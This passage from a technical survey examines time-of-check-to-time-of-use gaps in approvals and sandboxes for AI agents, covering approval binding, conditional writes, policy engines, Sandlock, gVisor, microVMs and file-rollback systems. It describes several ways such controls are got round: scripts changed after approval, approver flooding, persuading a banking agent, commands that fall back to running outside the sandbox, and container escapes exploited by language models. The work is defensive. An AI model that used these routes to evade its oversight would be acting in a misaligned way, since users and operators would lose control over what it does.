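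A digest covers only the data that went into it. The publishing script might read a list of folders from another file, or start a second script, and either can change while the first script stays the same. *Agent Approval Laundering* (2026) gives the example of `npm run build`, a common command for building JavaScript projects. The approved command stays the same, but a script it starts changes and now fetches something from the network.

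Wang's token has this limit too. The approved `git commit` included an unintended edit in 9 of 20 runs without the token and in 8 with it. In another test, a command approved by name ran a different program of the same name in all 20 runs. Wang didn't test the token on that case but expected it to make no difference, since everything the token records would stay the same.

The harness could compute a digest of the whole project, but then any edit, including the agent's own, would cancel the approval. It could also try to predict what a command will do. *Agent Approval Laundering* compared 111 approvals with records of what happened when the commands ran. In 40 of them, the approval's explicit fields left out some effect of the command. Taking account of what such commands normally do reduced this to 17, and adding other information available when the decision was made reduced it to 13. For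 the remaining cases, a sandbox can at least limit what the command reaches.

### Opening a file once

A path has the same weakness as a script's name. UT Austin slides on agent permissions recommend following any links in a path and then checking the result. In their example, this catches a link inside the project folder that leads to payroll data outside it.

However, the example code then returns another path, which leaves the same race as Janus's canonical paths. As in an operating system, the harness can avoid this race by opening the file before checking it and then passing the file descriptor to the executor, which removes the first condition.

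### Writing only if nothing has changed

An agent can't hold a remote database record open this way, but it can make its write conditional. HTTP has the If-Match header for this purpose. Say an agent reads a support ticket at version 7 and wants to close it. It sends the change on the condition that the ticket is still at version 7. If someone has edited the ticket in the meantime, the service refuses the change.

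The service compares the versions and writes the change as one operation, which leaves no gap after the comparison, so the fourth condition no longer holds. Fused tools only shorten the gap unless they also compare the two readings. Databases provide the same protection through transactions, which are groups of operations that take effect together or not at all.

If-Match compares only the version of the record. In Santos-Grueiro's tests, someone withdrew the approval for a change while the ticket stayed at version 7, and the write still went through. Checking with the approval service again before the write caught approvals that had already been withdrawn, but missed those withdrawn just after that check.

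His solution is a reservation, a single-use permit that the approval service issues for one exact change. The ticket service uses up the reservation in the same transaction as the write. This blocked the unauthorized write in every run, including those where the approval disappeared after the first check. But a reservation stays valid until it expires, even if someone withdraws the approval in the meantime. A shorter lifetime limits this risk, though more reservations then expire before the agent can use them.

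The same approval must also be both still valid and for the current version. Suppose a manager approves a change to version 7 of the ticket, and someone then edits the ticket, making it version 8. A second manager approves the change to version 8 but later withdraws that approval. If the software checks separately whether any approval is still valid and whether any approval names the current version, both checks pass, although nobody currently approves the change to version 8. Santos-Grueiro's software therefore requires a single approval to meet every condition.

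### What current products document

Kodathala and colleagues cite a survey in which 15 of 21 agent systems in real use relied on some form of approval while running. What those approvals cover varies a great deal. Santos-Grueiro examined several products, and the last row of this table comes from Kodathala and colleagues:

| Product | What ties the approval to the call |
|---|---|
| LangChain's approval feature | The call's position in the list of waiting calls |
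| OpenHands | One confirmation releases every waiting action |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | The call's ID and a fingerprint of its arguments, looked up when the call runs |
| Claude Code | For files, a second check of where the path leads when opening it |
| Codex | The documentation doesn't state what a one-time approval covers |
| Model Context Protocol's form questions | Nothing, because the answer isn't linked to any particular action |

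When a call runs, neither LangChain nor OpenHands rechecks whether the approval or the outside data has changed. Santos-Grueiro tested this in LangChain by changing one or the other while a call waited. LangChain carried out all 28 writes that no longer had valid approval. In matching runs, an added check blocked all 28.

Anthropic's *Configure permissions* describes a tiered system in which the type of tool determines whether Claude Code asks for permission and how far a "don't ask again" answer extends. Wang found that these settings don't fully specify which later calls a permission covers.

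According to Claude Code's documentation, a call still goes through the usual permission steps if a hook returns no decision. Hooks can also rewrite a call's arguments, and some of those rewrites never reach auto mode's reviewer.

### Rules that don't depend on the model

*Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) describes the Open Agent Passport, which replaces the approver with fixed rules. The passport is a signed list of what an agent may do and within what limits, such as payments of up to $5,000. Before running each tool call, the harness sends it to a policy engine, which refuses it if the passport doesn't list that kind of action or if an argument breaks a limit. The engine only compares numbers and looks up names in lists, so the same call always gets the same answer. If the engine is unavailable, the harness refuses the call.

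Uchibeke tested this in a public game where players tried to talk an AI banking agent into making transfers. At the easiest level, which had permissive rules, 588 of 788 attempts (74.6%) succeeded. At the hardest level, none of 879 attempts succeeded, and a $5,000 prize went unclaimed.

The difference is less impressive than it looks because the strict policy gave the agent no capabilities and a $0 spending limit, so almost any working rule engine would have stopped the transfers. It is more useful to know that players often persuaded the model and the engine still blocked the transfer. Uchibeke, who founded the company behind the passport, notes that players chose their own levels, so the comparison isn't a randomized trial. *APort Vault* (2026), a follow-up, tests 14 models from eight laboratories and varies how the rules are enforced, which should separate the effect of the rules from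 that of the model.

The passport removes a TOCTOU gap only if the harness calls the engine every time and then runs exactly the arguments the engine checked. The design also allows for sending a call to a person, but the reference software doesn't do this yet.

PORTICO, a system described in *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026), deals with permissions that last too long. In the paper's example, an agent adding a timeout setting to a program starts with access to one source file and its tests, then asks for a second file. PORTICO checks the request against a task contract written in advance and, if the contract allows it, gives the agent a temporary handle for that file. The handle stops working once the tests pass. The agent can't prolong its access by saying it still needs the file, because only trusted events, such as a test result or a person's decision, can change a permission.

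PORTICO refused all ten attempts by an agent to reuse a permission after its subtask had ended. A version without expiry allowed all ten. This is a small test of a rule the software was built to enforce, but it isolates the effect of ending the permission. PORTICO handled one request at a time in these tests. If an agent makes several calls at once, PORTICO must check the handle again immediately before each action, because the permission could otherwise end between the check and the use.

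Both systems also depend on whoever writes the rules. Rashidi found that every enforcement method in his survey assumed an honest policy author, and none dealt with mistakes in the policy.

### What the remedies cost

Stricter approvals mean more questions for the user. The policy tested in *Agent Approval Laundering* required another approval in 17 of 18 cases, including some where the command did nothing beyond what the original approval covered. A rule that required another approval only for added effects reduced this to 7 of 18.

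People who get many approval requests may stop reading them. In five of the frameworks that Kodathala and colleagues tested, an agent could raise 20 requests in one turn. They could check for a limit on requests in seven frameworks, and none had one. Even with ASU, which does have limits, flooding the approver with requests succeeded 45% to 60% of the time. The approver in that test was simulated, so these rates don't measure how real people behave.

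When 15 language models acted as approvers, ASU's description of the call raised the share of attacks they caught from 30% to 98%, but they also refused 16% of harmless requests that resembled attacks. Placeholder text in the test material caused most of those refusals, so the rate may be lower in real use. The separate phone added no measurable benefit over a trusted confirmation on the agent's own computer, which suggests that most of the improvement came from the description.

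Digests can cause calls to be refused for purely technical reasons. Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit also ties approvals to a digest, but it writes decimal numbers in Python's format. Three of five sample numbers would have given a different digest in software written in another programming language. Such a mismatch blocks the call, which is annoying but safe.

Conditional writes fail more often when many agents share a record. Santos-Grueiro had 16 workers try to change the same ticket at the same version. Only one could succeed, because its write created a new version, and the other 15 had to read the ticket again. A single agent can also cause its own writes to fail. All five models he tested sent two approved changes to a ticket in one message, and the first change made the second out of date. Tying the approval only to the fields that matter would avoid some of these failures, but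 someone then has to decide which fields matter.

Speed is a smaller concern, since a model needs seconds to plan its next step. The passport's policy engine took a median of 53 milliseconds, and Santos-Grueiro's complete route from approval to write took 47 to 57 milliseconds.

Some services don't offer conditional writes. The harness must then either check as late as possible and accept the remaining gap, or send every change through its own gateway, which applies changes one at a time. The gateway works only if nobody can reach the service another way, which an ordinary customer of the service can't arrange.

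Even perfect binding applies to only one call at a time. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) describes sequences in which the user would allow each step but has forbidden the combined result. It proposes showing the approver what the next action would complete, given the earlier ones. The Open Agent Passport has the same weakness, since someone could split a large payment into several that each stay under the limit. A draft of its next version adds running totals.

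## What isolation closes the gap, and what does it leave open?

Tying an approval to a tool call protects only that call. If the call runs a script, the script makes its own system calls, which nobody has approved. *AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) reports about 28,000 decisions on system calls for an average coding task. A sandbox has to make those calls safe without asking someone to approve each one.

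Say an agent runs a build script that may use only the folder "/project", and the script asks to open "/project/notes.txt". Isolation can protect this request in three ways:

- **Keep the checked argument out of the script's reach.** If the checker copies the path into its own memory and the system opens the file from that copy, the script can't change the text. This removes the second condition for a TOCTOU flaw, that someone else can write to the value.
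- **Keep the file from changing.** The sandbox can give the script a private view of the files, which removes the second condition for the file itself. It can also halt every process that might interfere, which removes the third condition, that a party with a reason to change the value can act in time.
- **Limit what the script can reach.** If the sandbox contains only the project, a changed path leads to nothing the script couldn't already open. Someone may still be able to change the path in time, but has no reason to, because the change gains them nothing.

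Limiting which files a program or agent can reach is the least fragile of these measures, because it works no matter when the check happens. But it doesn't protect the files that remain within reach.

### Sandlock's division of labor

Cong Wang proposed his changes to seccomp for a sandbox called Sandlock. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes a design that assigns each decision to the earliest part of the system that can make it safely. The kernel enforces decisions that depend only on the settings, and a supervisor handles those that depend on what the program does as it runs. If neither can decide without a race, Sandlock refuses the call.

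| What the policy controls | What enforces it |
|---|---|
| Folders the program may read or write | Landlock |
| TCP ports it may use, if the host doesn't matter | Landlock |
| System calls it may never make | A seccomp filter |
| Hosts it may contact | The supervisor |
| Web addresses and types of web request | A local proxy to which the supervisor redirects the traffic |
| Programs it starts, and their arguments | The supervisor, if the user has supplied a policy for this |
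| File changes that should wait for review | The supervisor or a separate file system |

File paths never reach the supervisor's policy code, because Landlock checks the file itself.

Network addresses go to the supervisor, which checks a copy of the address and uses that copy to make the connection itself, through a duplicate of the program's socket (its handle for the connection). It also confirms that the notification is still valid, in case the program has exited and another has been given its process ID.

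A host name is an indirect argument too, because its owner can point it to a different address. Sandlock looks up each permitted name once at the start and uses the same address for the whole run. A policy can't allow every host under a domain, though, because Sandlock needs a definite list of names to look up.

### Freezing a program to read its arguments

Starting a new program is harder, because a supervisor can't do it on another process's behalf and has to use the continue response.

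Sandlock makes that response safe by first halting everything else that could change the arguments. It uses ptrace to stop the program's other threads and any processes that share its memory, then reads the arguments and lets the call continue. The kernel still reads them a second time, but nothing could have changed them in between.

This works only if Sandlock tracks every process that might share the memory, so it uses ptrace to register each new process or thread before any of its code runs. If the system blocks ptrace, Sandlock does not start the program. Wang's first kernel proposal, in early May 2026, had described Sandlock as having to either run with special rights or leave the race open. Freezing avoids both, though the tracking makes new processes slower to create.

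Wang and Zheng use these arguments to detect when the work enters a new phase. When an agent finishes installing packages and starts running the tests, for example, the supervisor can take away network access. Wang and Zheng don't rely on the arguments to contain a hostile program, which could rename a forbidden tool or include its own version.

On an ordinary workstation, Sandlock added about 5 milliseconds to a program's startup time. Docker took about 44 times as long as Sandlock to run the same command. Redis, a database that handles many small requests, performed 75,200 writes a second under Sandlock and 75,500 without it, a difference within the variation between runs. In Docker, it reached about 76% of its unsandboxed speed.

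The Redis test mostly exercised rules in the kernel, so it barely measures the supervisor's overhead. When the supervisor had to handle every network message, a round trip took 55 microseconds instead of 20. The added delay would hardly slow an agent, because a request to a language model takes at least a tenth of a second.

Wang and Zheng also tested Sandlock on ten cases where it should allow or refuse something, and it behaved correctly in all of them. None involved a thread trying to change an argument during a call, so the support for its handling of races comes from its design.

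### A kernel in a program, or a kernel of its own

gVisor replaces the kernel as far as the sandboxed program is concerned. gVisor's documentation describes its largest component, the Sentry, as an application kernel: it handles system calls, memory, threads and signals, but runs as an ordinary program on the host computer. In one configuration, according to *Gvisor inside* (2018), gVisor changes the processor setting that determines where system calls go, so that they reach its own handler.

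The Sentry copies the path from the program's memory into its own and carries out the call from that copy. According to gVisor's introduction to the code, the Sentry doesn't simply redirect the program's calls to the host's kernel. It makes some calls to the host for its own purposes, but the host's kernel never rereads the path from the program's memory.

gVisor doesn't repair races inside the program it runs. If a program checks a file by name and then opens it by name, as xterm did, it has the same flaw under gVisor. The gap may even be longer. A post on gVisor's blog about software that fails only under gVisor lists TOCTOU races "amplified by system call overhead" among the possible causes.

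A micro virtual machine, or microVM, is a stripped-down simulated computer that starts quickly. Firecracker is a common system for running microVMs. Each microVM has its own kernel, called the guest kernel. When a program in the microVM opens a file, the guest kernel reads the path from the program's memory, as an ordinary kernel would. The host typically receives only a request for certain blocks of a virtual disk, with no path in it.

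A microVM therefore does not remove the race. A supervisor inside it that uses a continue response can still approve one path while the guest kernel opens another. The microVM helps because that other path can lead only to files inside the virtual machine.

| Arrangement | Who reads the argument to check it | Who reads it to act on it | What protects it in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor with a continue response | The supervisor | The host's kernel, from the program's memory | Nothing |
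| Sandlock's folder rules | The host's kernel | The host's kernel, from the same copy | The check applies to the file already found |
| Sandlock's network rules | The supervisor | The supervisor, from the same copy | The program can't write to the copy |
| Sandlock when a program starts another | The supervisor | The host's kernel, from the program's memory | Other threads and processes that share the memory are frozen |
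| gVisor | The Sentry | The Sentry, from its own copy | The program can't write to the copy |
| MicroVM | Nobody, unless a check runs inside it | The guest kernel, from the program's memory | Nothing, but the argument can name only what the guest can reach |

Any of these sandboxes can also protect the tool call if the harness runs outside the sandbox. Code that the agent runs inside it then can't reach the parsed call, the saved approvals or the keys that sign them. Joos and Pradel tested their system this way, with the agent's tools in a container separate from both the agent and the software that checked its system calls.

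### File changes that wait for review

Lee Badger's idea was to check what a call had done and then repair the damage. It failed for wrappers because some damage is hard to undo, but a file system can make it workable by holding changes back. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) built such a file system, YoloFS, which runs in the Linux kernel between the agent's commands and the ordinary file system.

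When a command edits, renames or deletes a file, YoloFS records the change and shows later commands the new version, but leaves the original file unchanged. After each command, it takes a snapshot and tells the agent which files changed. The agent can return to an earlier snapshot if something looks wrong. Only the user can commit the changes to the real files.

Reading a secret can't be undone, so YoloFS allows an access rule for each folder or file. If the rule is "ask", YoloFS makes the program wait until the user answers. The answer can become a lasting rule for that path, whatever command uses it.

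The team tested YoloFS with Claude Code on 11 tasks in which an ordinary-looking command did hidden damage, such as a code formatter that also deleted documentation. The agent noticed and undid the damage in eight. In the other three, including one where a deployment script deleted the source folder, the agent accepted the damage as normal, but YoloFS still held the changes for the user to review. These projects had only 10 to 41 lines of code, so unexpected changes were easy to spot.

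On 112 routine tasks, Claude Code succeeded 99% of the time with YoloFS and 98% without it. It asked the user an average of 0.4 questions per task with YoloFS, down from 0.9 without it. YoloFS read and wrote a large file at speeds within 2% of the ordinary file system's.

Because the user reviews the result, it doesn't matter whether an argument changed along the way. But the commit is a separate step, and a process that the agent left running might change a file between the review and the commit. The paper describes a review after the agent has finished, but it doesn't describe a lock on the changes. The software could close this gap by ending every process in the session before the review, or by committing only the snapshot the user saw.

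*DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) also saves the memory of running processes. It is for agents that try several solutions and go back when one fails. If only the files were restored, a process would still act on contents it had read earlier that no longer exist, so DeltaBox restores the files and memory together.

DeltaBox takes 10.83 milliseconds to save a snapshot, and does so while the agent waits for the language model. Restoring one takes 1.86 milliseconds on average. On the same tasks, E2B, a sandbox that snapshots whole microVMs, took 1,072 milliseconds to save a snapshot and 425 to restore one.

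DeltaBox runs inside a microVM and gives each attempt its own writable layer over shared, read-only files, so one attempt can't change a project file that another has just checked. The attempts still share the guest kernel, the network proxy and any files outside the project, and DeltaBox doesn't save or restore these.

Rolling back can reopen a gap by restoring an approval that was already used. Some agent frameworks did this when they restored a saved run, and a sandbox could do the same if it kept its record of used approvals among the files it restores.

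### Checking the request a browser sends

An agent that clicks by position may hit the wrong thing if the page changes. *ceLLMate* (Meng, Feng and colleagues, 2025) checks the resulting web requests instead of the clicks. Its browser extension holds each request, determines what the request would do on that site, and applies a policy. A click meant to open a shopping cart but that lands on the "buy" button produces a purchase request, which the policy can block.

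ceLLMate needs an "agent sitemap" to interpret the requests, which lists the requests a site accepts and what each one does. Meng and colleagues expect site owners to write these sitemaps. They wrote one by hand for GitLab, a code-sharing site.

They say this design blocks TOCTOU attacks that manipulate the page, because the policy never depends on how the page looks. That holds as long as the request contains everything the policy needs. For a rule such as "buy only if the total is under $50", the extension may have to read the total from the checkout page and keep it until the agent places the order. The shop calculates the actual charge on its own server, so the charge may differ from the total the extension read.

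The saved total can be out of date if, for example, the agent changes a quantity and orders before the page updates. Meng and colleagues reduce this risk by slowing the agent down to give the page time to update. That wouldn't help if the price changed on the server and the page never showed it. The shop could close the gap by refusing any order whose total differed from the one the agent expected, much as a conditional write does.

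In a test on GitLab, ceLLMate blocked all 12 attacks, which scripts carried out directly as though an attacker had taken complete control of the agent. Every attack needed an action that the policy forbade, such as adding the attacker's login key, so the test shows that enforcement works but not that the policy would stop an attack using permitted actions. ceLLMate made a series of page visits take 7.25% to 15% longer, depending on the length of the sitemap. ceLLMate doesn't inspect WebSockets, a type of connection that many sites use for live updates.

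### How makers sandbox their coding agents

Zhong and colleagues compared six coding agents in spring 2026. Each agent has built-in tools for reading and editing files and a shell tool that can run any command. The sandboxes provided by the agents' makers apply to the shell commands.

| Agent | Sandbox for shell commands | Technology | Edits to project files with built-in tools |
|---|---|---|---|
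| Claude Code | The user has to turn it on | Bubblewrap | Asks first |
| Codex CLI | On, but commands can fall back to running outside it | Landlock | Allowed |
| OpenCode | None | None | Allowed |
| Gemini CLI | The user has to turn it on | Docker | Asks first |
| Cursor | On, but commands can fall back to running outside it | Landlock | Allowed |
| Copilot in VS Code | The user has to turn it on | Bubblewrap | Asks first |

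Bubblewrap is a small Linux tool that gives a program a restricted view of the file system without needing administrator rights.

The fallback exists because sandboxes often block legitimate work. Users reported that sandboxes stopped test suites, builds and access to graphics processors. When a command fails inside the sandbox, the agent offers to run it again outside. In Anderson's terms, the protection is then no longer always invoked.

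Asking the user for approval doesn't help much either. In the tests with hidden damage, Codex ran each command in its sandbox, hit a restriction, and asked the user for permission to run it outside. The user could see the command but not what it would do to the files. Zhong and colleagues also found that repeated requests push people to turn the sandbox off.

### What a working sandbox still allows

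An agent can do a lot of harm with access it legitimately has. Zhong and colleagues collected 207 reports in which an agent damaged or leaked files, or in which someone demonstrated how it could. In 42% of them, the harm reached beyond the agent's project. Confining the agent to its project might have prevented much of that harm, but not the harm inside it, because an agent that may edit the project can also delete it.

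Joos and Pradel try to catch such misuse with AgentBouncer, which uses a language model to judge system calls. The kernel passes calls to a separate process, and fixed rules and earlier decisions settle nearly all of them. The model decides the rest, about eight per task, based on whether each call is safe and whether the task needs it. Across 340 attacks, AgentBouncer reduced the success rate from 99.41% to 10.59%. Tasks without an attack took an average of 108 seconds, up from 60.

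When they removed the model and refused everything the fixed rules didn't allow, no attack succeeded, but the agent completed only 8.24% of its tasks, down from 72.94%. They take this as evidence that fixed rules can't suit open-ended work. The comparison is rather unfair to fixed rules, because theirs didn't let the agent write to the project it was supposed to fix, which most sandboxes for coding agents would allow.

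AgentBouncer has a TOCTOU gap between calls because it reuses its decisions for the rest of the task. If the model allows a script to run and someone then rewrites the script, the new version runs under the old decision. Joos and Pradel point out that the new script still has to make further system calls to do any harm, and AgentBouncer checks those too, which limits what the script can do under the outdated approval.

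There may also be a gap within a single call. They write that allowed calls "proceed as usual". If this means those calls receive a continue response, another thread could change a path after the model has judged it.

Credentials are a different problem, because an agent often needs a key to use a service, and any code that can read the key can use it too. Restricting the network helps only partly, because an attacker may have an account on a service that the agent is allowed to contact. Wang and Zheng suggest splitting the work into stages with separate sandboxes, so that the code that reads private data has no network access and passes on only its results, but hostile code in the first stage can still control what it passes on.

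Remote services are outside every sandbox described here. Dong and colleagues note that after a rollback the agent can safely repeat a download but not necessarily a database write. The service would have to undo that write. Sandlock can hold back file changes but not network requests. Wang and Zheng want it to delay outgoing requests until the user approves the whole stage, but this would work only for requests whose answers the agent doesn't need right away.

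Shared folders bring semantic races back even when the sandbox is strong. Suppose the harness runs on the host, the agent's code runs in a microVM, and both can access the project folder. If the harness checks a path in that folder and then opens it by name, code in the microVM can redirect the path in between. OpenClaw had a race of this general kind when writing files for its OpenShell sandbox. The harness has to open files in the folder as carefully as if there were no microVM.

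The sandbox can have flaws too. Rashidi describes one in runc, the software that starts containers for Docker and many other systems. runc left a file descriptor open to a folder on the host, and a malicious container could use it to escape. He also cites a benchmark in which researchers planted known weaknesses in containers, and capable language models found and exploited them. At Pwn2Own Berlin 2026, a hacking contest, participants demonstrated working attacks on Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. The rules excluded attacks that made the model misbehave without crossing a security boundary.

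### Is a process sandbox enough?

Programs in Sandlock share a kernel with everything else on the computer, so a flaw in that kernel could let one of them escape. gVisor's *Security Model* explains that kernels contain bugs a program can exploit by opening an unusual combination of files, passing crafted arguments, or racing several threads against each other. gVisor and microVMs put another kernel between the program and the host kernel, so an attacker usually needs a second flaw to reach the host.

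Wang and Zheng argue that this protection adds too much overhead for an agent that works on a developer's own machine and may run dozens of short commands a minute. They put the start-up time at about 100 milliseconds for Firecracker, 200 for gVisor and 300 for Docker without administrator rights, compared with 6 for Sandlock. Containers and microVMs also need disk images, and Firecracker needs hardware support for virtual machines.

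They are arguing for their own design, and Wang founded the company that develops it. Wang (2026) makes the same case in the summary of a conference talk, where he says containers and microVMs add about 100 milliseconds "on every launch". The paper reports benchmarks against Docker only, so its start-up times for gVisor and Firecracker are weaker evidence.

The comparison also assumes a new container or microVM for each command. An agent could instead start one microVM per session and run every command inside it, so the 100-millisecond delay would occur only once. DeltaBox does roughly this, running many attempts in a single microVM. But commands that share a microVM can interfere with each other's files and memory, so sharing one doesn't replace Sandlock's separate rules for each command.

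The two sides agree more than the sales pitch suggests. Wang and Zheng leave kernel flaws out of their threat model and say that a microVM "remains the right answer" when hostile programs from different customers share a machine. It is less clear what a developer should do when an agent on a single-user machine downloads a package that turns out to be malicious, since that code is just as hostile.

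For that case, the safest arrangement is probably a process sandbox inside a microVM. The process sandbox checks files and network addresses at points where the program can't change them, and the microVM limits the damage if the guest kernel has a flaw. On a laptop, the drawbacks are slower I/O, longer start-up time and the need to share the project folder. Rashidi found that researchers almost never test competing isolation designs on the same benchmark, so there is little evidence of how much safer this arrangement would be.
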